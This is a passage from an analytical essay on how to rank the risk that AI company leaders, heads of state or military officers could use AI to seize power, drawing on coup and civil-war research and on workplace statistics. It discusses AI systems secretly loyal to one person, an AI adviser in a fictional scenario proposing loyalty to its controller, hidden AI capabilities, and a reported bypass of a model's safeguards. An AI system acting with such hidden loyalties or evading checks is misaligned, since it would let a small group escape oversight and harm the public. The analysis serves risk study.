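Ordinary coups already work partly this way. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Few soldiers want to fight others from their own country, so most side with whoever seems to be winning. A faction with a tenth of the army can win even if the rest prefer the old government, as long as each unit thinks the others have accepted the new one. Such a faction creates its opening by using the forces it has, so an analyst who counted loyal units beforehand would not have seen one.

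The same logic applies to established democracies, where Davidson and colleagues say even attempted military coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing those soldiers with machines that obey one person would remove this protection.

Refusal can also undo a coup after it has succeeded. Davidson told AXRP about military rulers in Ghana who faced such widespread discontent that they handed power back to a more democratic government. The rulers needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function. With capable enough AI, rulers in that position might replace the people who wouldn't cooperate.

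The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why arms manufacturers don't stage coups, since they have plenty of fighter planes. Davidson knew of no case where one had, and suggested two reasons. The weapons need soldiers to operate them, and soldiers are committed to the rule of law. A country also buys from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire with each other. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a company whose AI designed most of the military's systems would not need to conspire with other manufacturers.

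Davidson and colleagues think exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous even if no army or ministry had installed it. If everybody had similar systems, they could keep one another in check. In one of the study's scenarios, AI systems make up for the rank or office that usurpers have usually needed. A chief executive who holds no public office and commands no troops controls enough automated industry to switch it to making weapons.

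Davidson was more cautious in the AXRP interview, saying it was much less clear that exclusive access would be enough by itself. It would be enough if superintelligent AI could do everything its boldest forecasters expect. Otherwise, the actor would most obviously use it for advice on getting loyal systems adopted across the government and the army. On that view, the actor still needs an opening inside the state, and the AI helps create it.

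A lead can also widen without anyone plotting to widen it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a toy calculation in which two economies grow along the same accelerating curve, e^(t²), with one of them one unit of time ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. Real growth may look nothing like this, but if an AI company's systems improved along such a curve, the company's means would grow together with its lead over rivals, which counts as opportunity.

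Heads of state could gain an opening more slowly. Governments that live on oil revenue often become less accountable than those that tax their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if AI companies pay most of the taxes. Citizens would then have less power to resist a leader who was dismantling the courts or the legislature.

### A smaller coalition

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a ruler with a loyal automated army and civil service could rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. That would take AI able to replace soldiers and officials. An argument prompted by Claude Mythos in 2026 depends on much less capable AI. Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release, can find and exploit software flaws largely by itself, so a group that wanted to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment would need fewer people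 and less expertise.

When a plot needs fewer people, there are fewer chances for somebody to refuse or warn the authorities. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 90% chance of joining and keeping quiet, independently of the others. A plot that needs 20 people then has a 12% chance of getting started, while one that needs five has a 59% chance, even though the plotter's wishes and the state's defences are the same.

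To take control, however, a small group that can shut down computer networks still has to get an army and a civil service to obey it, or at least to stand aside. The Mythos argument therefore better supports the claim that such a group could start a crisis than the claim that it could use one to take control.

Anthropic's response also shows how an opening can close. Anthropic gave selected companies that run important infrastructure early access to Mythos so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Other developers' models, and eventually models that anyone can download, will probably gain similar abilities. That would reduce any one company's lead but also give many more small groups the means to cause a crisis. Actors near the bottom of a ranking would gain on those at the top.

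### Opportunists

Davidson and colleagues suggest that many people might be opportunistic about seizing power, acting only if they happen to find that they can. They infer that making sure nobody ends up in a position where a coup would be easy might prevent most attempts. Safeguards of this kind could work even if a determined person could remove them, because an opportunist wouldn't make the effort.

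When the odds of success are better, an actor needs less motive to try to seize power. An opening can also create the motive, because an opportunist may not have thought of seizing power until it appeared.

One of the study's scenarios follows a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project. Nothing suggests that Reeves took the job to rule. As the project approaches superintelligence, Reeves begins to fear that defence officials will turn it into a weapon, and an AI adviser that only Reeves can use proposes making all future systems loyal to Reeves. An analyst who interviewed Reeves on the day of the appointment might reasonably have given a low motive score. Because the scenario is fictional, it illustrates a possible path but can't show how often anyone would take it.

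Motive might also grow in small steps. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thought it quite likely that company leaders would use their AI to become a little more influential. After enough small gains, the remaining step to seizing power could look minor to a leader.

Whether safeguards would stop most attempts depends on what proportion of potential usurpers are opportunists. For example, among 100 people who would seize power if it were easy, safeguards might stop every opportunist and a quarter of the people determined to create their own opening. That would leave 15 people who remain a threat if 80 of the 100 were opportunists, but 60 if only 20 were. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate the proportion, and doing so would be hard because an opportunist who never gets an opening looks like anybody else.

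### Other people's motives

An AI company could be dangerous even if its leader had no wish to rule, because somebody else might take control of its systems. Davidson told AXRP that a determined government could gain a great deal of control over how companies' AI is used, since it has powerful security agencies and a near-monopoly on force. Companies might find it hard to refuse a head of state who demanded systems without guardrails. The Mythos argument extends this to plotters outside government, who might try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever organisation controls access to the most capable AI. Restricting a dangerous model protects the public from casual misuse, but it also makes it easier for such people to identify which organisation to target.

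Borrowing somebody else's means has a precedent. Davidson mentions the "banana republics", poor countries where rich American companies had great influence, and a fruit company that arranged a military coup to help its business. The company had the motive and the money, and it used another country's soldiers.

Ambitious people could also gain control of the systems by becoming the company's leader. Suppose the present leader would try to seize power in 1% of openings, but there is a 20% chance that someone who would try in half of them will have taken over by the time an opening comes. The chance of an attempt is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%, and less than a tenth of that comes from the present leader.

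An analyst has to decide whether to score people or posts. In a ranking of posts, motive should cover everyone who might hold the post during the period. In a ranking of people, the possibility that a head of state will take over a company's AI should count toward the head of state's means. Adding it to the company leader's motive as well would count the same danger twice.

### The feasibility hypothesis

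If there is reliably somebody willing to use strong means and good openings, scoring motive adds little to a forecast. *Beyond greed and grievance* (Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner, 2009) proposes a similar idea for civil war. Its *feasibility hypothesis* is that rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily feasible. On this view, whoever is first to organise the rebellion supplies its motive, which may be political, religious or simply profit. The paper adapts the idea from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, whose "Machiavelli Theorem" holds that nobody passes up a profitable opportunity for violence.

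On this account, rebellion is rarely feasible because armies are expensive. Many groups hate their government, but very few can raise enough money to pay for an army. The Tamil Tigers, a fairly small rebel group in Sri Lanka, spent an estimated $200 million to $350 million a year, at least a fifth of the economic output of the region they controlled. Britain's Conservative Party, then the main opposition, spent about $50 million.

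Collier and colleagues tested the hypothesis on civil wars between 1965 and 2004. They counted a conflict as a civil war if the national government was involved, at least 1,000 people died in battle in a year, and the weaker side inflicted at least 5% of the deaths. In their main analysis, they estimated the chance that a war would break out in a country during a five-year period, using data on 1,063 such periods across 172 countries, in which 71 wars broke out. A country with average characteristics had a 4.6% chance.

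They looked for features that should make rebellion easier or harder without changing anybody's reasons to rebel. One was France's practice of protecting the governments of its former African colonies with troops stationed in the region. Another was the share of the population who were men aged 15 to 29, the group rebels mostly recruit from. The third was mountainous terrain, where rebels can hide.

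| Comparison | Risk when rebellion is harder | Risk when rebellion is easier |
|---|---|---|
| With French protection, or without | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| Average share of young men, or double | 4.6% | 19.7% |
| Nepal if it were flat, or as it is | 3.5% | 7% |

By contrast, measures of inequality and political rights made no significant difference. When the researchers combined all three features, the risk was 0.6% in a country where rebellion was hard and 32.9% in one where it was easy. Fearon and Laitin (2003) had similarly found that they could identify where civil wars had begun fairly well from conditions favouring insurgency, but not from measures of grievance.

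The headline contrasts are weaker than they first appear. The results for young men and mountains both miss the usual standard of statistical significance. If neither had any effect, chance alone would produce results at least this strong about 12% and 14% of the time, respectively. Doubling the average share of young men would also mean that about half of all males in the country were between 15 and 29, which is true of very few real populations. In their most extreme comparison, Collier and colleagues put the chance of war somewhere in a territory of five small countries where rebellion is easy at 99.8%. But they give each country a 28.5% chance, which implies only about 81% for the five if the risks are independent.

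The French result is statistically significant but rests on only four wars in 107 five-year periods. It lost significance when the researchers added separate controls for being any former French colony and for being in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither control was significant, and the French result became significant again when the researchers dropped both.

### Measures of feasibility that may capture grievance

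A more basic objection is that the same fact can indicate both an opportunity and a grievance. Nathan (2005), in *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics*, raised this objection to an earlier study by Collier and Hoeffler, which treated low income and poor schooling as signs that rebels could recruit cheaply. People may also rebel because they are poor and uneducated. The study counted political repression as a grievance, but severe repression also makes rebellion harder, so the two effects could cancel out and make it falsely appear that grievance doesn't matter.

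Collier and colleagues chose their newer measures partly to avoid this problem, but they concede that two of them don't fully avoid it. Mountain regions may be unusually poor, and older people may exploit the young in a country with many young men. The researchers couldn't think of an equivalent explanation for French protection, so the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis is based on four wars.

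Other researchers improved the measures of grievance. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) argued that scholars had dismissed grievances on questionable grounds because they looked at inequality between individuals rather than between ethnic groups. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch) then built group measures for whole countries and found that civil war was significantly more likely where an ethnic group was far poorer than the national average, or where the state shut large groups out of national politics. These measures also predicted wars in held-back data better than conventional models did.

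Motive had looked unimportant partly because researchers had measured it badly. Likewise, if a motive score in a ranking of potential usurpers fails to predict anything, that may be only because the analyst was guessing.

Fearon and Laitin give a better reason for leaving motive out. They accept that grievances often motivate rebels, but say that grievances are too common to distinguish countries that have civil wars from those that don't. This is compatible with multiplying the three factors, because if motive is high everywhere, it raises every country's score by about the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking.

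That reasoning works for countries because each contains so many possible rebels. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being willing to lead a revolt, the chance that at least one is willing is over 99% among 500 people able to do it, about 18% among 20 senior officers, and 1% for a single chief executive. The feasibility hypothesis is therefore a good reason to worry less about motive when ranking a large class, such as all officers with troops near a capital, but not to ignore the motive of one named person, unless that person's means are likely to pass to others.

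### When strong means close openings

Means can also work against the actor who has them, because other people notice. Davidson and colleagues say that today anyone who tried to build a private army would be caught and stopped long before it could challenge a national one. Assembling a large force takes many people and a long time, and someone involved will reveal it.

An AI company would face similar resistance. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state who thought a company might stage a coup would want to stop it. Armed forces already have serious security practices and worry about foreign spies inside AI companies, so they may well check what they buy. A hidden loyalty that passed every test could still be discovered years later if somebody had kept a copy of the system and invented a better test. A head of state runs less of this risk because they can openly ask for obedient systems.

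Rivals can also close openings. Davidson suggested that if there were two leading developers, each one's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties, and the military could give one company's system the power to shut down machines run by the other's. AI surveillance could also help expose a group plotting a coup, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although it would help an authoritarian ruler find dissenters just as well.

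Money from raw materials may be an example of means that help both sides in a civil war. Collier and colleagues found that a country's risk of civil war rises with its exports of oil, minerals and other raw materials, from 2.2% with no such exports to 5% when they make up about a quarter of the economy, and then falls as their share grows further. Rebels can steal or extort some of the money, but Collier and Hoeffler had earlier suggested that a government with very large revenues can afford to buy off its opponents.

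Intervening to prevent a coup can also provoke one. In the scenario of the chief executive with the automated factories, the executive orders an attack when the government tries to break up the company. Until then, attempting a coup would have put the executive's wealth and influence at risk, but the break-up threatens to take them away anyway.

Scrutiny works only while outsiders can see an actor's means and are strong enough to respond. Davidson and colleagues warn that a small group might conceal how capable its AI is, in which case its means would grow unnoticed. An actor could also become too strong to stop. Opportunity might therefore first fall and then rise as means increase, as it does for these three invented company leaders.

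| Leader's position | Means | Opportunity | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to attract attention | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Strong enough to alarm the government | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| Too strong for anyone to stop | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.8 |

The product ranks the leader who has alarmed the government last, while the average ranks the weakest leader last. Both rank the strongest leader first, but only if the analyst notices that the government can no longer intervene. An analyst who kept the middle row's opportunity score of 0.15 would give the strongest leader a product of 0.135, barely above the weakest leader's.

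## What tests on data show about the rules

There is no dataset of AI-enabled seizures of power for testing the averaging, product and minimum rules. The closest substitute is research on workplaces and schools, where psychologists use ability, motivation and sometimes opportunity to explain performance. These correspond roughly to means, motive and opportunity. The behaviour is much more ordinary, but it is common and researchers can measure its outcomes.

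### Ability and motivation at work

Many psychologists have assumed that performance depends on ability multiplied by motivation. Victor Vroom, whose expectancy theory explains effort by what people expect to get from it, wrote in 1964 that the effects of ability and motivation on performance were interactive rather than additive. Textbooks taught the idea, although few studies had tested it directly and their results conflicted.

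Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They looked through more than 3,000 studies and found 57 that seemed suitable, with objective tests of cognitive ability and measures of motivation and performance. None reported all the figures needed to compare a sum with a product, so they asked the original researchers for their data. Each analysis used 40 to 55 samples, covering 8,507 to 11,283 people in jobs, training courses and laboratory simulations of work.

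Their main test, *moderated multiple regression*, has two steps. The first predicts performance (P) from ability (A) and motivation (M) separately:

P = b0 + b1·A + b2·M + error

The second adds the product of the two:

P = b0 + b1·A + b2·M + b3·A·M + error

The b's are the weights that fit the data best. In the second equation, an extra point of ability adds b1 + b3·M to performance, so if b3 is positive, ability helps motivated people more than unmotivated ones. Statisticians call this an *interaction*. If b3 is zero, an extra point of ability adds the same amount to everyone's performance, as under the averaging rule.

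Adding the product raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance only from 0.56 to 0.58. Of the variation in performance that the equation with the product explained, ability and motivation, as separate terms, together accounted for about 91% and their product for about 9%. These figures pool all three settings. The product's share was 17% for performance in actual jobs, 10% in training and 2% in the laboratory.

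Even the 9% is probably too high. Adding a term to a regression never worsens its fit to the data it was estimated from, so chance alone gives the interaction some share in every sample, and a larger one in small samples. The share was indeed larger in smaller samples, and it was 12% in published studies but only 2% in unpublished ones.

In 23 of 67 analyses, ability mattered noticeably more when motivation was high, as it would if the two were multiplied. In 17 it mattered noticeably less, and in the other 27 there was little difference. Van Iddekinge and colleagues concluded that employers should set a minimum for applicants' total score instead of a separate minimum for each measure, so that a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

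### How a product can look like a sum

Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression*, objected that this test can detect an interaction but usually can't show whether ability and motivation also have separate effects. The test enters ability and motivation into the equation first and attributes to them everything they can predict as a sum, even if they affect performance only through their product.

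They illustrated this with 1,000 simulated cases. Each case had two scores that averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts about two-thirds of the scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The outcome was one score multiplied by the other. Yet in the regression, the separate effects accounted for 98% of the variation and the interaction for 2%.

The reason is easy to see if each score is written as the average plus a deviation, a for ability and m for motivation:

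(0.5 + a) × (0.5 + m) = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5m + a·m

The two middle terms are a sum. Only the last term is an interaction, and it is tiny when the deviations are small. If both deviations are 0.1, each middle term is 0.05 and the last is 0.01. Even if both scores were spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1, a sum would still explain 86% of the variation in a pure product and 75% of the variation under the minimum rule. So the 9% share that Van Iddekinge's team found for the interaction does not refute the product rule.

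Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues replied the same year, in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, that their critics had simulated the wrong thing. They reserve the term "pure multiplying" for an outcome that depends only on the last term, a·m. Ability would then help people with above-average motivation and harm people with below-average motivation, which they reasonably call unrealistic. But the critics' simulation is the right one for the product rule as an analyst would use it in a ranking, because nobody who multiplies means by motive thinks that extra tanks make a reluctant general less dangerous.

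The reply is more convincing on the data. Vancouver and colleagues had recommended fitting the second equation in a single step and checking only whether b3 was statistically significant. The product of two scores usually overlaps heavily with the scores, but McClelland, Irwin and colleagues (2016) show in *Multicollinearity is a red herring in the search for moderator variables* that the overlap does not affect this check. Van Iddekinge and colleagues ran the check on 69 combinations of measures from 42 studies and found no significant interaction in 62 of the combinations (90%). Two of the seven significant interactions went in the opposite direction to the theory. Chance alone would be expected to produce three or four significant results out of 69.

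But most of these studies were too small to detect the kind of interaction in the critics' simulation. By the reply's calculation, a sample of 159 is enough to detect an interaction that explains an extra 5% of the variation in performance, and the average study had 215 people. But if ability and motivation explain 20% of the variation and the interaction adds only a fiftieth of that, as in the simulation, it explains an extra 0.4%, and a study would need roughly 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting it. One far larger study, of 9,396 people in military training, found no significant interaction. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled the correlations from all the analyses, adding the interaction raised the explained variation from 20.2% to 20.4%.

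The product rule also doesn't easily explain why ability mattered almost equally at different levels of motivation. Under that rule, the value of an extra point of ability is proportional to motivation. In the critics' simulation, an extra point is therefore worth 50% more for somebody one standard deviation above average motivation than for somebody one below (0.6 against 0.4). In the real data, the difference was about 14% (0.25 against 0.22). For a product to give such a small difference, average motivation would have to be more than ten standard deviations above zero, compared with five in the simulation. Errors in measuring motivation could explain part of the gap, but the simplest reading is that ability and motivation roughly add up, at least among the kinds of people in these studies.

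### People with no ability or no motivation

Vancouver and colleagues also offered a thought experiment in which the muscular Dwayne Johnson and the less muscular Jim Parsons could each lift a barbell. If both are absorbed in video games and have no motivation to lift it, Johnson's strength makes no difference. If both are paralysed, neither can lift it, however motivated he is. Multiplying ability by motivation correctly gives zero in both cases, whereas adding them would give Johnson a score above zero for his strength even when he has no motivation.

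Van Iddekinge and colleagues accept that multiplication works in these cases, but say that real organisations contain no such people. Employers don't hire people with no physical ability for physically demanding jobs, and people with no motivation tend to quit or get fired.

Both sides can be right. The sum that best fits the critics' simulated data is half of ability plus half of motivation, minus 0.25. This sum closely matches the true product for ordinary people but fails badly for somebody with no motivation.

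| Ability | Motivation | True product | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first three rows, the two formulas differ by at most 0.01. In the last row, the sum gives a person with perfect ability and no motivation the same score as an average worker. A researcher with data only on people like those in the first three rows would have no way to notice this.

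Statisticians call this problem *range restriction*. A sample of employees leaves out people the employer rejected or fired, so it covers only part of the range of ability and motivation. Researchers can partly correct for this if they know how much more varied the wider population is. In the 2018 study, the correction raised the correlation between ability and performance from 0.33 to 0.44 but left the one between motivation and performance at 0.29. The original studies contained less information about how the range of motivation might be restricted, so Van Iddekinge and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effects of motivation.

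In their reply, they point out that these corrections did not increase support for a product. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because standard corrections assume that a straight-line relationship continues outside the observed range, and the two sides disagree about whether it continues all the way to zero.

The laboratory results are harder to dismiss, because experimenters can create a wider range of motivation than employers would tolerate. Van Iddekinge and colleagues therefore expected larger interactions in the laboratory, but they found smaller ones. Still, anyone who volunteers for an experiment and sits down to the task has at least some motivation to do it.

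A shortlist of people who might use AI to seize power is also restricted, but mainly on means. It includes only people who control something like an AI company, an army or a state. They don't have to want to rule, so their motive may be as low as zero. Ambition helps people reach such positions, which may keep some of the least power-hungry off the list, but plenty of people who want to run a company may have no wish to overthrow a government.

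The workplace studies therefore leave out the kind of people who may fill most of the shortlist, those who are extremely capable of doing something but have no wish to do it. The choice of rule also matters most for these people. Suppose means scores on the list run from 0.7 to 1 and motive scores from 0.01 to 0.5. Under the product rule, differences in means could change an actor's score by a factor of about 1.4 at most, while differences in motive could change it by a factor of up to 50. Under averaging, the two would matter much more equally.

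### Evidence for products and bottlenecks

Large studies sometimes find that two factors reinforce each other. *Conscientiousness and cognitive ability as predictors of academic achievement* (Meyer, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) combined four datasets covering 18,637 upper secondary school students in Germany. Cognitive ability was more strongly associated with achievement among conscientious students, though the interaction was small. Most of the workplace studies had too few people to detect an effect that small. The result doesn't directly contradict the workplace findings, because Van Iddekinge's team had excluded general measures of conscientiousness as too broad to stand in for motivation.

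Reinholt, Pedersen and Foss (2011), in *Why a Central Network Position Isn't Enough*, also included opportunity. They studied how much 705 employees of a consultancy learned from and taught their colleagues, and measured opportunity by how central each employee was in the firm's network of contacts. They found a three-way interaction on top of the separate effects, which a simple sum would leave out. Employees exchanged the most knowledge when they were central, motivated and able, though a sum would also predict that.

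A product also did slightly better than a sum in *Comparing predictive validity of additive versus multiplicative AMO models to explain attitudinal outcomes* (Martinez-Tomas and Marin-Garcia, 2026), which used survey data on 3,386 Spanish workers. However, the outcome was job satisfaction, and the models explained at most 10% of the variation in it across the whole sample. Feeling satisfied with a job is also very different from carrying out a plan, so this result adds little to the case for multiplying.

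The best evidence for the minimum rule is *How motivation, opportunity, and ability drive knowledge sharing*, by Siemsen, Roth and Balasubramanian. In their model, the weakest of the three factors limits how much knowledge an employee shares. This bottleneck model fitted their data better than the usual multiplicative one. It implies that managers should find and improve each employee's weakest factor, because improving the others would achieve little.

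A better fit is only modest evidence because the two rules are hard to tell apart. If two factors are spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1, the lower of the two scores has a correlation of 0.96 with their product. A bottleneck rule also suits knowledge sharing particularly well because knowledge sharing is an amount. An employee who knows enough for ten useful conversations a week but has time for only two will have two conversations. The probability of a seizure of power, however, is usually lower than the probability of its least likely stage.

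The right rule may also depend on the task. In *Teams and Project Performance*, Dasí, Pedersen and colleagues (2021) expected a bottleneck to predict success best in simple projects, where a team mostly needs enough ability to apply what it already knows. They expected a product to do better for complicated projects, because those teams usually start with at least some ability, motivation and support, and improving one can strengthen the others. For example, training can make people more confident and so more motivated. By this reasoning, a coup would be closer to a complicated project, although a plotter can't count on starting with all three.

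The question remains open even for ordinary work. The review *Examining the Ability, Motivation and Opportunity (AMO) framework in HRM research* (2023) lists poor understanding of how the three factors interact among the reasons this field of research is at a crossroads.

### Methods built for necessary conditions

Regression estimates how much a factor adds on average, but an analyst who thinks motive is necessary wants to know whether seizures of power ever happen without it. Two methods address this kind of question more directly.

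In 2003 the political scientist Bear Braumoeller proposed *Boolean statistical models*, for outcomes that need several conditions at once or any one of several. For an event that needs two conditions, the model is:

P(event) = F(a0 + a1·x) × F(b0 + b1·z)

F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In a study of coups, x might be the number of troops a general has near the capital, and z might measure discontent among officers. The researcher decides which measures belong to which condition, then finds the values of the a's and b's that make the observed events most likely. If either condition would be enough, the model instead uses the formula for the chance that at least one of several routes is available. The raw measures don't need a true zero, because the curve turns them into probabilities before the model multiplies them.

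The more usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression, adds up the factors and converts the total to a probability using a single curve. For rare events, this behaves almost like a product. Suppose an actor with weak means and weak motive has a 0.1% chance of seizing power, and that strong means and strong motive each multiply the odds by ten. Either one alone raises the chance to about 1%, and both together raise it to about 9%. Strong motive therefore adds less than 1 percentage point when means are weak but about 8 points when they are strong, although the equation contains no interaction term. Researchers who use ordinary logistic regression to study civil wars, as in the work on the feasibility hypothesis, have therefore not shown that the factors compensate for one another as they would in an average.

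Boolean models need many events. With only a few, very different combinations of a's and b's can fit the data about equally well, so the researcher can't tell whether there was no coup because officers were loyal or because they lacked troops.

The management researcher Jan Dul introduced the second method, *necessary condition analysis*, in 2016. An analyst plots every case on a graph, with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical. If the condition is necessary for a high outcome, the upper left corner will be empty, because no case combines a high outcome with a low level of the condition. The analyst draws a line along the upper edge of the points and measures the empty area above it as a share of the total area where points could lie. A share of 0 means no constraint, and a larger share means a stronger one.

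Researchers can turn the same line into a table of how much of each condition a given outcome requires, in effect a set of cut-offs that rise with the outcome. *Symmetrical and asymmetrical insights into student adoption of AI-enhanced digital educational systems* does this for students' intention to use AI-based learning systems. For intention to reach the 30% level, only the system's responsiveness had to reach a minimum, which was 0.3%. At 60%, responsiveness and perceived usefulness each had to reach 1.3%. All the conditions became necessary only at the highest level of intention. A requirement of around 1% restricts hardly anybody, so a condition can count as necessary in this analysis and still be nearly useless for telling cases apart.

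When events are rare, the corner may be empty by chance. Suppose there had been five AI-enabled seizures of power, all by people with a strong motive. If 60% of the people in a position to try had a strong motive, and motive made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance that all five had a strong motive. A single misjudged case could also put a point in the corner and make a necessary condition look unnecessary.

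Researchers would also have to score motive before they knew who had made an attempt. Otherwise motive would look necessary even if it weren't, because anyone who has tried to take over a country has shown some wish to do so.

### From workplaces to coups

Evidence that motivation and ability combine additively among employees who are already working has little bearing on who would attempt a coup, because job performance varies by degree, while an actor either attempts a coup or doesn't. A worker with half the usual motivation may do half the usual work, but a general with half the motivation that a coup requires won't attempt one.

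Research on ability and motivation may be more relevant once an attempt to seize power is under way. In the additive analyses by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, the two were equally important for job performance, which supervisors usually judge over long periods. Ability accounted for 71% of the variation the two explained in laboratory tasks, and 83% in training. The researchers attribute this partly to people trying harder on short tasks. A coup is also usually short, and its participants have strong reasons to do their best, so differences in means may matter more at that stage than differences in how much the plotters want to win. This is only an analogy, since the studies did not examine coups.

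Unlike plotters, workers rarely face anyone who is trying to make them fail. Ability and motivation were also almost unrelated in the 2018 data (correlation 0.07). Among potential usurpers, strong means can create a motive by improving the odds of success, or remove an opportunity by alarming a government. Weights estimated from factors that vary independently would not capture either effect, even if they were right for workers.

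Concealment would make a direct test very difficult even if there were enough cases. Van Iddekinge and colleagues mention the risk that people distort their answers about effort when the stakes are high, and someone planning a coup has far more reason to lie than a job applicant. Such errors are especially damaging when researchers look for an interaction. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than error. For an interaction between two unrelated factors, it is roughly the two factors' reliabilities multiplied together. If means had a reliability of 0.9 and motive 0.3, the interaction's reliability would be only 0.27. A researcher could then easily find that motive barely mattered and didn't interact with means, even if the product rule were exactly right.

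## How each rule reorders AI company leaders, heads of state and military officers

There is no data to settle which rule is right, so it helps to know how much the choice changes the ranking. The illustrative scores below are for three roles in a democracy with leading AI companies, and are not estimates for any real person.

| Role | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Average | Product | Lowest | Highest |
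|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leader | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.095 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Head of state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.533 | 0.150 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Senior military officer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.567 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The company leader has the strongest AI systems and plenty of money, but no strong wish to rule. The head of state wants power more than the other two do and has legal authority over forces that might refuse an illegal order. The officer commands well-placed troops during a crisis and is almost certainly loyal.

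The company leader, the head of state and the officer each come first under at least one rule. Averaging puts the officer first, the company leader second and the head of state last. Multiplying reverses that order, as does taking the minimum. Taking the maximum puts the company leader first, then the officer, then the head of state. A motive cut-off of 0.1 removes the officer, and averaging then puts the company leader narrowly ahead of the head of state.

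The head of state's score of 0.150 is a product of ratings, so it is not a 15% chance of seizing power. Calculating that chance would require multiplying conditional probabilities.

### How little it takes to reverse the order

The highest and lowest averages differ by only 0.033, so even a slight penalty for uneven scores is enough to change the ranking. In the equal-weight power mean, lowering ρ makes it harder for strong factors to make up for weak ones. The averaging order holds down to ρ = 0.82 and has completely reversed by 0.81. At ρ = 0.8, the head of state scores 0.533, the company leader 0.532 and the officer 0.530. An analyst could therefore let strong factors make up for weak ones almost as easily as a plain average does and still get the product's ranking.

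If the average gives motive just over 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between means and opportunity, the head of state again ranks first, followed by the company leader and then the officer.

The officer's first place under averaging also depends on a doubtful opportunity score of 0.85, which assumes a crisis in which other units would probably stand aside. If the analyst lowered the score below 0.75, the officer would drop to last.

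The product leaves wider gaps. The head of state's score is about 1.6 times the company leader's and 4.4 times the officer's. But the company leader would overtake the head of state with a motive score of 0.32 instead of 0.20, and the officer would with 0.23 instead of 0.05. An error of that size would not be surprising, because it is hard to guess what a general privately wants.

### A head of state who can switch off a model

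Events in 2026 give some grounds for changing the scores, most clearly for the head of state's legal authority. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees, from its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The United States had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

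Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly. The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress. The administration describes its arrangements with developers as a voluntary framework but has not published the text. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers.

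The authority to withdraw a model counts as means. Keeping the rules secret counts as opportunity, because Congress and the courts can't easily check rules they haven't seen. The think tank imagines a government that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to the best models before an election and refuses the other party. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the example illustrates how secrecy could help a head of state who wanted to stay in power.

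Raising the head of state's means from 0.50 to 0.60 would increase the average to 0.567, equal to the officer's, and the product to 0.180. Also raising opportunity to 0.70 would increase the average to 0.600 and the product to 0.210, which would put the head of state first under both rules.

There are good reasons not to go much further. The government lifted the controls in less than three weeks, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The law is also uncertain. Rozenshtein says it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

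Switching off a model is much easier than gaining control of it. The order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but gave the president no new AI workforce. A head of state could use such a power to keep a company from resisting a seizure of power, but would still need loyal AI systems or people to carry out the seizure.

The episode is weaker evidence about motive. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's response to concerns about Fable 5. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic agrees that there was a report, and in a July statement covered by MLex's *Anthropic says US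 government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it identified the researchers as Amazon's. But it says they had found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

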